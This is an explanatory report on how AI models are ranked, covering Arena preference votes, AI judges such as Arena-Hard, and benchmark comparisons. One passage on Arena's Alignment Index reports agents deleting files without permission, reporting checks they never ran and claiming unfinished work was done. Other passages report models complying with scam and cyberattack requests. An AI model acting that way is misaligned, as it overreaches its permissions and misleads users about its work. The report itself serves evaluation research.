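Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, worked out how many votes it takes to establish that people prefer one model to another. The answer depends on the margin δ, which is the share of decisive votes the better model wins, minus one half. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of announcing one that isn't there, the number of votes needed is roughly:

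n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Lee's formula squares the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. The table shows the votes needed for several margins and the equivalent lead on Arena's scale.

| Better model's share of decisive votes | Lead in points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100 | 134 |
| 60% | 70 | 263 |
| 56% | 42 | 731 |
| 53% | 21 | 2,922 |
| 51% | 7 | 26,300 |

In most pairs of models on Arena, voters clearly prefer one model. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found a median margin of 0.32, meaning that the better model won about 82% of the time, and 26 votes would be enough to show that it was better. But 17.6% of pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, as did 41% on a similar site for code. These close comparisons matter most for a release announcement, since a developer usually wants to show that its model beats the previous version or the nearest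 competitor.

Two models may still differ when a comparison finds no significant difference. A trial with 300 votes will usually miss a real 53–47 preference. Lee also proves that a better method of collecting votes can't help if the difference is small and spread across all kinds of prompts, as it mostly is on Arena. A curated set of questions can help by making the results vary less from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't always. The closest tenth of pairs on MT-Bench, a small curated test, needed at least 1,175 votes each, compared with 395 on Arena.

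Lee's figures apply to two models judged directly against each other. Arena's regression also uses each model's results against shared opponents, so it can tell the two apart with fewer direct votes. Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score, and models whose intervals overlap can share a rank.

Ranks are less stable than scores. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that Huang and colleagues (2026) found that dropping a handful of preferences can change which model comes first. If the top two models are a fraction of a point apart, removing a few well-chosen votes will swap them but hardly change their scores, and a visitor comparing the two would still be almost equally likely to prefer either. The finding is a good reason to ignore the difference between first and second place when the intervals overlap, but not to doubt a lead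 of 100 points. When Qwen advertises "#6 in Text", readers need the interval to know whether sixth place differs from third or tenth.

### Do voters' standards stay the same?

People may also judge the same answer differently from one year to the next. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. All the votes compared models that never changed, either because the developer had published a dated version or because the model's weights were public. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, so changes in a model's reputation couldn't explain changes in the votes.

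Voters became harsher. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But the order of the models held steady. In 2024, when most votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

A simple model of voting shows how both can be true. Each voter has a minimum standard and rejects both answers if neither meets it. As the standard rises, voters reject more pairs, but they still choose the better answer from the pairs they don't reject. Voters who read more closely and notice more flaws would produce the same pattern, and Chen and colleagues count both changes as getting pickier.

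They also checked whether the voters or the questions had changed instead. The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, so new voters don't fully explain the rise. Those who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere. The rise persisted for easy English prompts, for single questions and in each of the seven most common languages. The evidence on individuals is a little weaker than it sounds, because a "voter" in the data is a network address, which a family or an office may share. The data also include labels for each prompt's difficulty but not the prompt itself, so questions could have become harder in ways the labels miss.

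Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that the average model in August 2024 would have been expected to win 78% of the time against the average model from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so voters' standards had risen about as fast as the models had improved.

A change in people's standards matters little for a ranking but a lot for any score that depends on whether they find an answer good enough. A chat service's thumbs-up rate can fall from one year to the next even if the model is no worse, and a developer that trains on ratings from both years mixes two standards. Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models in the comparison, measuring how much harsher people have become towards them, and subtracting that amount. When they estimated the drift from other models' battles and removed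 it, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

The drift can affect Arena-style scores slightly if "both are bad" counts as half a win for each side. If a model wins 60% of decisive votes against a rival and there are no ordinary ties, its lead would be about 59 points when 15.5% of voters reject both answers. The lead would fall to about 54 points if 23.3% rejected both, even though nobody had changed their mind about which model was better.

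### Whose preferences count?

Arena's voters are people who have heard of a site for comparing AI models, visit it and choose to vote, so there is no reason to expect them to resemble the users of any particular product. The public voting data can't show how different they are, because the records Chen and colleagues used include the language of the prompt but not the voter's age, occupation or education.

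A model's score depends as much on what visitors ask as on who they are. Arena classes about a third of its prompts as hard and 5.5% as expert-level, and publishes separate leaderboards for fields such as law, medicine and writing. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The battles that Arena began to count in May 2026 involve longer, harder requests and more coding than the older ones, so a model that is good at coding could gain points even if neither the model nor voters' tastes had changed. A hospital or school choosing a chatbot would learn more from the leaderboard for its own field than from the overall score, though the confidence intervals will be wider because there are fewer votes.

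Even with a perfectly representative sample, a single preference score can hide opposite preferences, and so can a reward model's score. Suppose 60% of voters choose model A nine times out of ten, and the other 40% choose model B nine times out of ten. A wins 58% of all votes, which gives it a lead of 56 Elo points. It would have the same lead if every voter chose it 58% of the time. In the first case, however, switching everyone to A would make 40% of users noticeably less happy.

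Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much such differences matter by modeling each vote as depending on an answer's accuracy, its style, the prompt and the voter's taste. For 53% of users, the best model was not the one that was best for the average user. They then simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers to each prompt. People would prefer its choice to the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model, 54% of the time if the service used only the prompt, and 65% of the time if it also used the user's tastes.

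The models that this personalized service chose averaged 63 on an index of capability benchmarks where Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 70. People's preferences can therefore differ from benchmark scores even when no one is being fooled, because users want different kinds of answers, such as a table or two sentences. Telling Gemini about the user's preferences in its instructions worked about as well as switching between models, which suggests that much of voters' disagreement is about how a model presents its answers.

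Accuracy was still the most valued attribute of an answer, although users differed widely in how much weight they gave it. This finding calls for some caution because an AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer, and the statistical model assumes that nobody prefers a less accurate answer when everything else is equal. The win rates are also predictions from the fitted model, not results from a live test, and they cover only English-language battles among models from 2025 or earlier.

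Kirk and colleagues (2024) sampled raters differently for the PRISM dataset, recruiting 1,500 people from 75 countries, including representative samples from Britain and the United States. They recorded each person's background alongside ratings of answers from 21 models. A model's rank depended in part on where the raters lived. A developer can use this kind of data to identify whose preferences its model matches, which isn't possible from Arena's overall score or Qwen's phrase "user preferences".

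### Selective testing

A developer can also influence its score by choosing which model to enter. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score that put it in second place. The score came from a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which the public could not download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could see what voters had liked, revised its policies, and added the public version to the site, where it ranked around 32nd.

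The two versions show how much tuning for votes can raise a model's preference score. Voters clearly preferred the experimental version, but Meta released the other one to the public. We can't tell from this episode whether the experimental version was less accurate, because Meta never released it for others to test.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. Arena let developers test many unreleased models under code names and publish only the best one's score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before the Llama 4 release. They also argued that closed models from large companies appeared in more battles than open ones, giving those companies more data on what Arena's visitors ask and like. Finally, they objected that old battles become a poor guide to current performance as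 prompts change and Arena retires models.

Testing many versions of a model inflates the highest score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical models whose measured scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points too high. That is enough to make an even match look like a 53–47 lead. By Lee's formula, establishing a real lead of that size would take nearly 3,000 direct votes.

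In practice the versions differ, so the developer also learns which one Arena's visitors like best. This second advantage is harder to correct. New votes after the release will gradually remove the part of the score that was due to luck, but if the winning version suits Arena's visitors better than it suits other users, more votes from those visitors won't remove that advantage.

LMArena replied that it was not treating developers unfairly, because any of them could submit models and some chose to test more than others. It continued to allow tests of unreleased models. It explains that companies test different numbers of versions "depending on their needs", and that a score becomes public only if the company decides to release that version. By April 2025 the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with a little over 400 public models.

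In September 2025, Arena began labeling the scores of models it had tested anonymously "preliminary" until the released model collects enough new votes. This addresses lucky scores and, to some extent, developers releasing something other than what they tested. It doesn't tell readers how many versions the developer tested, but Arena could print that number next to the score.

Arena also has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, and its intended customers include AI developers. There is no public evidence that paying affects a model's rank. Arena has released the code that calculates its rankings, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* shows how to run it on the site's public datasets. Outsiders can use these to check the arithmetic,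 but not to find out which models were shown most often in private tests or which results a developer chose not to publish.

### What Arena measures beyond votes

In 2026 Arena began to publish scores that don't depend only on which answer people like. The most relevant to accuracy is its factuality leaderboard, released in July. Arena checked more than 2 million claims from answers in about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles, counting a claim as factual if credible sources on the internet support it. It then mixes the results with the ordinary votes in a combined Bradley–Terry model, giving factuality a weight of 25% by default. The weight is meant to keep both appealing but unreliable models and truthful but unhelpful ones from reaching the top.

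Choosing 25% is a judgment about how much factual accuracy should count, and someone who wants medical information might reasonably set it much higher. Most visitors won't see the adjusted ranking. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), they have to open the filters, click on "Corrections" and select it.

Agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands, searching the web or editing files. They are harder to rank by votes because a user may not see everything an agent did. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, therefore also records what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the resulting file, complain or have to ask again. Arena counted 160,480 such tasks in one week, and the largest category was writing code, at 17.5%.

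Behavior, like votes, needs interpretation. Agent Arena's steerability measure was originally based only on whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. In September, Arena extended the measure to every turn that can be judged.

The Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, uses these agent sessions to detect unauthorized actions, false attributions and claims that unfinished work is done. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they hadn't run.

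"Alignment" means something different here than in Qwen's model card. An agent might tell a user that all the tests have passed when it hasn't run them. A user who believes this may well vote for that agent over a rival that admits the tests are still failing. The win rate would then reward the failure that the Alignment Index is supposed to catch. A model could improve on either measure while getting worse on the other, so a release note that mentions both "Arena" and "alignment" should specify which leaderboard it is citing.

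Arena's newest ranking, from December 2026, measures how often models help with dangerous requests, and it doesn't use votes or live sessions. According to *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Arena selected 735 such requests from real conversations, including requests for help with scams and cyberattacks, and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models working in a sealed environment. Another AI model judged whether they had helped. On average they complied in about 15% of runs, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. The people who made these requests presumably wanted an answer, so a model does well on this test by going against its user's preference.

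Votes take time to accumulate, so in July 2026 Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval scores, which estimate a new model's rating on real tasks before people have voted on it. These scores appear on the same leaderboards as the scores from human votes.

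## Can an AI judge stand in for users?

An AI judge can usually tell which of two clearly unequal models people would prefer. It is much less reliable when the models are close, and its verdict on a single pair of answers may change if it judges them again. That matters for Qwen's claim about users, because most of the "Alignment" scores supporting it come from AI judges.

Developers use AI judges mainly because they are cheap and fast. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of testing one model on the first version of Arena-Hard at $20 for 1,000 judgments. At that price, a developer can test every new version during training, while on Arena it has to wait for visitors to vote. The prompts also stay the same, so a higher score can't come from a change in what visitors ask. Outsiders can rerun the test with the same judge, which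 in Qwen's case was GPT-4.1.

### How Arena-Hard v2 works

The Berkeley group behind Chatbot Arena built Arena-Hard from prompts submitted by the site's visitors. For the first version, Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts. They removed duplicates, prompts that weren't in English and conversations with more than one turn, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt out of seven, with one point for each quality it had, such as being specific, being complex or requiring technical accuracy. The team dropped prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

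This selection favors technical problems. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, only about 18% scored 6 or more. Questions about US presidents, such as who held the office in 1975, were one low-scoring topic. The test therefore leaves out many of the short factual questions where a wrong answer would be easiest to catch.

Version 2 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Of the hard prompts, 253 are on coding and 247 are on mathematics. Each model's answers are compared with the same baseline answers, from OpenAI's o3-mini on the hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative ones. The baseline model scores 50 by definition.

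Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reprints the judge's instructions. For each pair of answers, the judge has to:

1. Write its own answer to the prompt.
2. Compare both answers with its own, and identify and correct any mistakes.
3. Consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise and, where it matters, creative.
4. Identify important information that the answers leave out.
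5. Choose one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.

Accuracy nominally counts on Arena-Hard, but the judge is given no reference answer and has only the one it wrote itself before judging. If it makes the same mistake as one of the models, it may mark the other model's correct answer wrong.

The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picked whichever answer came first, each model would win once and the bias would cancel out.

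### What a score of 79.2 means

The score is a weighted win rate. A significantly better answer counts as three wins, a slightly better one as one win, and a tie as half a win:

score = (3 × strong wins + slight wins + ½ × ties) / (3 × strong wins + slight wins + ties + slight losses + 3 × strong losses)

Suppose a judge gives a model 45 strong wins, 20 slight wins, 10 ties, 20 slight losses and 5 strong losses. The model scores 160/200, or 80%, although the judge preferred its answers only 65 times out of 100. Another model could score 80% with 75 slight wins, 10 ties and 15 slight losses. The weighting helps separate models that win narrowly from models that win by a lot, but readers can't work out the share of preferred answers from the score alone.

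The July model's 79.2 therefore means that it earned 79.2% of the weighted wins in its comparisons with the baseline. It doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 preferred 79.2% of its answers or that 79.2% of users would. Qwen doesn't specify in the card whether the figure includes the creative-writing prompts or whether it applied style control, the adjustment for length and formatting that Arena also uses. If the figure covers only the hard prompts, the baseline was o3-mini.

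A score like this is comparable only with scores from the same judge and baseline. A model 200 points above the baseline on Arena's scale should win 76% of the time, but only 64% against a baseline 100 points stronger. The leading models crowded together above 90 on the first version of Arena-Hard because they almost always beat its baseline, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023.

The judge matters too. The Arena-Hard documentation that Yorke consulted lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official setup and GPT-4.1 as an alternative, so even two correctly run v2 scores may come from different judges. Other users of the test have changed more than the judge. *SPARD* (2026) reports win rates on the creative-writing prompts with GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the baseline. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prints an "Arena Hard v2.0" rubric that can't produce a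 win rate, because the judge rates one answer at a time, from 1 to 10, for creativity, relevance and language quality.

### The writing tests

Creative Writing v3 has only 32 prompts. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that they are meant to expose weaknesses, for example by asking for humor, romance or an unusual perspective. A version of Claude Sonnet scores each story against a rubric and also compares stories in pairs, which gives each model an Elo rating. According to *SPARD*, the criteria focus on narrative flow and emotional depth.

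The July model's 87.5 looks like a rubric score, since Elo ratings usually run into the hundreds or thousands. A rubric score doesn't depend on a baseline opponent, but it does depend on how leniently the judge grades. Qwen names a judge only for Arena-Hard v2. Readers can compare the Creative Writing v3 and WritingBench scores with others in the same card if Qwen judged every model the same way, but comparisons with scores published elsewhere may be misleading.

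### How well do the scores match human votes?

The usual check is to rank a set of models by their test scores, rank them again by Arena scores, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Li and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.986 for Arena-Hard in 2024, after applying style control to both the test and the human votes. Papers often quote this figure, written as "98.6%", as evidence that Arena-Hard predicts human preferences.

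*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) repeated the check with 23 models and found lower correlations. Both columns of the table use Arena rankings with style control.

| Test | Li and colleagues, 20 models | Liu and colleagues, 23 models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.949 | 0.905 |
| Arena-Hard with style control | 0.986 | 0.882 |
| AlpacaEval with length control | 0.881 | 0.746 |
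| IFEval, lenient scoring | Not tested | 0.919 |

The two checks differ in more than the models they used. Li and colleagues compared the tests with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts, which gave Arena-Hard an advantage because its own prompts are similar. Liu and colleagues suggest that newer models are also harder to rank because they are stronger. Both checks used the first version of Arena-Hard, so they don't show how well version 2 with GPT-4.1 as the judge matches human votes.

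A correlation of 0.9 is still high, but the models in the newer check ranged from 10th to 119th place on Arena, and almost any reasonable test can distinguish models that far apart. For the ten highest-placed models, the scores Liu and colleagues publish give a correlation of only about 0.34. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, and correlations tend to fall when the range is narrower. But release announcements usually depend on close comparisons, and the evidence that Arena-Hard predicts votes in those cases is weak.

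One of the ten, an earlier Qwen model called Qwen2.5-72B, came fourth of the 23 on Arena-Hard but tenth on Arena. With style control, its Arena-Hard score tied for seventh, so part of the difference may come from the AI judge favoring its length or formatting. AI judges could also overrate the July model, though this result doesn't show that they do.

In the table, IFEval matched the Arena ranking slightly better than Arena-Hard did, even though its programs check only whether an answer obeys instructions. This is probably because better models tend to be better at most things, so a test can rank models much as voters do without measuring what the voters care about. Averaging a model's ranks on Arena-Hard and IFEval raised the correlation with the Arena ranking to 0.946, so the two tests seem to capture partly different things.

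In AlignEval, Liu and colleagues' own test, a model judges pairs of answers that GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet has already judged, and is scored on how well its verdicts agree with theirs. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.856 and 0.885 with Arena's, although the test uses no answers written by the models being ranked. Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a model's score by training it to judge better, without improving its answers.

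Arena itself has warned against treating Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena as interchangeable. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique of the site, reported a 112% gain from training on Arena's data. Arena replied that the experiment had measured the gain on Arena-Hard, with an AI judge and "no human labels", and that this was not representative of Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard can rank a varied set of models much as voters do and still exaggerate how much voters would notice a particular improvement.

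### Biases in AI judges

**Answer order.** Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and had to discard 50.7% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard prompts and 58.3% on AlpacaEval prompts, because its choice changed when they swapped the order of the answers. Random guessing would be inconsistent about as often. But GPT-4o can't have been guessing throughout, because its win rates ranked the 23 models much as Arena did, with a correlation of 0.911. It probably chose the better answer when the difference was clear and was swayed by position when it wasn't. The instructions also forbade ties, so it had to pick a winner even when it saw no difference. Arena-Hard's own procedure allows ties and judges both orders, so this bias should affect its results less.

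**Length.** When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its answers became 38% longer and its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, so the rise may not all be due to a bias toward length. With style control, the detailed answers scored 39.8, slightly below the 41.7 for ordinary ones.

**Formatting.** In the same experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a one-sentence instruction never to use markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. Its score fell from 78.6 to 61.7. Its answers also became about a fifth shorter, and the gap was still 13 points even with style control. The instruction may have made the content worse too, or style control may not have fully removed the effect of the judge's preference for formatting.

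**Bias toward related models.** With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, OpenAI's models ranked on average 0.6 places higher than human voters had put them, and Anthropic's ranked about one place lower. Liu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o ranked an earlier version of itself first among the 23 models, while Arena's voters ranked it third. These shifts are small and can't explain the July model's lead in Qwen's card. If GPT-4.1 favors related models, that should help GPT-4o, which scored 61.9.

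Using judges from different companies reduces this last bias. When Li and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the correlation with Arena rose to 0.965, from 0.932 for GPT-4 Turbo alone. The choice of a single judge mattered far more. The correlation was 0.770 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 for Llama 3 70B, so a capable model does not necessarily predict votes well.

Developers of these tests have also tried to correct for length. AlpacaEval, an older test, compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Its second version added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction depends on this quantity:

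tanh((length A − length B) / typical spread of the length gap)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so one extremely long answer can't dominate the estimate. But the formula gives a gap of 20 tokens the same value whether the answers have 500 and 520 tokens or 20 and 40. Arena-Hard instead divides the gap by the combined length of the two answers, which gives about 0.02 for the longer pair and 0.33 for the shorter pair. It also adjusts for headings, bold text and lists.

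The evidence is mixed on whether these corrections bring AI judges closer to people. In 2024, style control raised Arena-Hard's correlation with human votes from 0.949 to 0.986. In the newer check, style control lowered Arena-Hard's correlation from 0.905 to 0.882, and length control lowered AlpacaEval's from 0.761 to 0.746. The corrections still make it harder for a developer to gain points just by making answers longer.

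WildBench, which also uses an AI judge, addresses a different weakness, the narrow choice of prompts. Its prompts come from real users and are more evenly mixed than Arena-Hard's, including 14% creative writing and 17% requests for information.

### Would the judge give the same verdict again?

Yorke tested this on Arena-Hard v2 with GPT-4.1, the judge that Qwen used. In every run, the judge compared the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini. Yorke ran the standard setup three times in one day, with the same version of the judge and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. On a simpler scale that treats the five verdicts as evenly spaced, the scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5.

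The overall score was therefore stable to within about a point, but between any two runs the result changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The changes largely canceled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

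Changing the judge had a larger effect. In a separate set of runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the overall score by 4 points. Replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the overall score by only 0.2 points but changed the result on 38% of prompts. So two judges can give a model nearly the same overall score while often judging its individual answers differently.

Yorke chose two closely matched models, which makes changes between runs more likely. When the judge clearly preferred one answer, a rerun changed the result only about 5% of the time, compared with 43% when the first result was a tie. A model that easily beats the baseline should therefore get more stable results. Small differences can still affect a model's rank. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th in the three identical runs when scored by Arena-Hard's own method against 27 other models.

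Yorke also rewrote the instructions to put accuracy first, telling the judge to rate a correct answer above a more helpful but less correct one. The overall score fell by only 0.5 points, although the result changed on 27% of prompts. GPT-4.1 may already have been giving accuracy a lot of weight, or it may have missed the same errors under both sets of instructions. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nearly all the prompts lacked a known correct answer.

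Yorke could check the judge's verdict in one case, a programming prompt that came with three worked examples. When run, o3-mini's program passed all three and GPT-4.1 mini's failed all three, yet the standard judge declared a decisive win for GPT-4.1 mini. It reversed its verdict when Yorke repeated the test three months later. The judge given accuracy-first instructions and both of the other judges also picked the working program. An AI judge can therefore prefer a wrong answer even when the prompt contains everything needed to check it, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

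These unstable verdicts matter more in training than in ranking. A ranking averages over hundreds of prompts, but a developer that uses AI feedback turns each verdict into a preference pair. On two other programming prompts, both of the programs being compared produced the right output, but the judge sometimes named a winner, and the winner depended on the setup. Yorke suggests that training on such pairs may teach a model to improve the presentation of its answers rather than their quality, though the study didn't test this.

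### What the July model's gain says about users

On Arena-Hard v2, the July model leads the April model by 27.2 points and Kimi K2 by 13.1. Both leads are far larger than the 1-point difference between Yorke's reruns or the 4-point difference from changing the judge. GPT-4.1 clearly preferred the July model's answers and very probably would again. Visitors to Arena who ask similar questions would probably also prefer them to the April model's answers, because AI judges and voters usually agree when the difference is large.

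Why GPT-4.1 preferred them is less clear. Longer answers or heavier formatting could account for a good part of the gain, since one formatting instruction changed another model's score by 17 points. Qwen could rule this out by publishing a style-controlled score and the average length of each model's answers.

The July model may also have gained by solving more of the problems. Arena-Hard v2's hard prompts are all about coding or mathematics, and the July model improved at both. According to Qwen's card, its score rose from 24.7 to 70.3 on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems with known answers, and from 32.9 to 51.8 on the coding test LiveCodeBench. People prefer correct solutions, so this would be a real improvement for users, but it would be weak evidence for Qwen's claim, which is about "subjective and open-ended tasks".

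The writing tests are closer to that claim, but they too use only AI judges. Qwen could test whether people prefer the July model's writing to its predecessor's by showing them pairs of unlabeled stories or letters, one from each model. If readers preferred the July model's writing 60% of the time, about 260 votes would probably be enough to show it.

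## What does a preference score show that a capability benchmark does not?

A preference score measures how much people like a model's whole answer, including whether it is clear, complete and useful to the person who asked. A capability benchmark measures what share of a fixed set of tasks the model gets right. The two scores often rise together, because people tend to like correct answers, but they differ in five ways.

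| | Capability benchmark | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Matching a reference answer or passing a check | Winning a comparison with another answer |
| Who decides | The test's author, before any model answers | A voter or AI judge, after reading the answers |
| Does a correct answer exist? | Yes, for every task | Often not, and where one exists the voter may not know it |
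| Absolute or relative? | Absolute: it depends only on the model's own answers | Relative: it also depends on which rivals the model meets |
| How developers can inflate it | Training on the test questions, or guessing | Longer answers, more formatting, flattery, or testing many versions |

AI-judged tests such as Arena-Hard fall in between, with fixed prompts but no list of correct answers.

### One question scored both ways

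*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how many million British thermal units of heat a short ton of coal coke releases when it burns, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. Suppose four models give the answers below, and the one with the wrong figure also explains clearly what the figure means and why steelmakers need it.

| Answer | Right-or-wrong score | AA-Omniscience score |
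|---|---|---|
| 24.8, with no explanation | 1 | 1 |
| 25, with no explanation | 0 | 0 |
| 28.0, with a clear explanation | 0 | −1 |
| "I'm not certain" | 0 | 0 |

The explanation adds no points under either system, but it could decide a vote. Suppose 70% of voters don't know the figure, and 80% of them prefer the wrong answer, 28.0 with an explanation, to the correct answer, 24.8 without one. Only 10% of the voters who know the figure prefer the wrong answer. It then wins 59% of the votes.

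Benchmarks that grade against a reference answer work poorly for questions with many good answers. If a user asks why steelmakers burn coke instead of coal, no reference answer can cover every good explanation, but voters can still judge which explanation helped them more.

### Ten models compared on both scores

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared preference and capability scores for ten models built from the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion parameters. Ten AI agents, each running on a different company's model, did the post-training. They chose the data and wrote the training code, with six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for calls to their own models. All ten began with instruction tuning, and six went on to preference tuning.

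The researchers ran the finished models on 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and 4 for safety. To put different tests on one scale, they measured how far each model had moved from the base model towards NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own post-trained version:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base score)

For example, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the base model scored 14.6, NVIDIA Instruct 66.0 and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra 46.0. The Astra-trained model closed 61% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct. Its overall progress was 76%, the highest of the ten. Overall progress is the median over the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than 10 points.

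For the human ratings, visitors to a research conference and to a website voted in blind battles like Arena's. The ratings use 795 of the 1,291 votes that remained after checks on the voters, all from battles without web search. With style control, the Astra-trained model and NVIDIA Instruct were nearly level, at 1,095 and 1,094. Without it, NVIDIA Instruct led by 21 points.

The table shows how closely several measures matched the order in which voters ranked the ten agent-trained models, without style control.

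| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| WildBench (AI judge, prompts from real users) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (AI judge) | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| Median length of answers in the battles | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.77 |
| Overall benchmark progress | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

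Voters generally preferred the models that did better on benchmarks. But the length of a model's answers predicted its rating about as well as its overall progress did. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share was 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

Huang and colleagues note that, with only ten models, any correlation weaker than about 0.65 could be chance. The rough 95% range is 0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.73, and −0.6 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.10 on AIME. AIME also did little to separate these models. It has only 30 problems, and nine of the ten models scored 20% or less, including three that solved none.

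The exception was the model trained by Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 66.7% on AIME, three times NVIDIA Instruct's score with reasoning off, but came eighth of ten in the style-controlled ratings. Muse Spark 1.3 had trained it on long worked solutions, which helped it solve competition problems but made it worse at answering people. In 8.6% of its answers to visitors, the hidden reasoning used up the space allowed, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

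A benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is by penalizing a formatting error that a person reading the answers would hardly notice. The model trained by Step 5 Preview scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, far below chance, because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers left out the required last line, "Answer:" followed by a letter.

Test questions can contaminate training data without anyone meaning to cheat. Huang and colleagues searched the agents' data and found that no agent had trained on a benchmark's test set. But public datasets contained 189 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They also contained the first problem of AIME 2026, which had appeared word for word, with a solution, in 2024.

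### What happened after the agents saw the votes

In a second stage, each agent received the records of its own model's battles and had three more days to improve the model. Eight of the ten models then moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct in the style-controlled ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Median benchmark progress rose by only 2 percentage points. Across the ten models, the correlation between the change in benchmark progress and the change in rating was −0.19, so models with larger rating gains did not tend to improve more on benchmarks.

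The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 rating points on NVIDIA Instruct but only 4 points of benchmark progress. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The gain remained after style control, so either the longer answers were better or the adjustment removed too little of the effect of length. The Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, so another agent overstated the effect of length when it concluded from its battles that length was "the only lever" on votes.

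The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points while its benchmark progress fell from 57% to 39%. Much of the fall came from formatting. On GPQA Diamond, the model left out the "Answer:" line in 1,435 answers, up from 80. A more serious change, which was not visible in the votes, was that its score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests.

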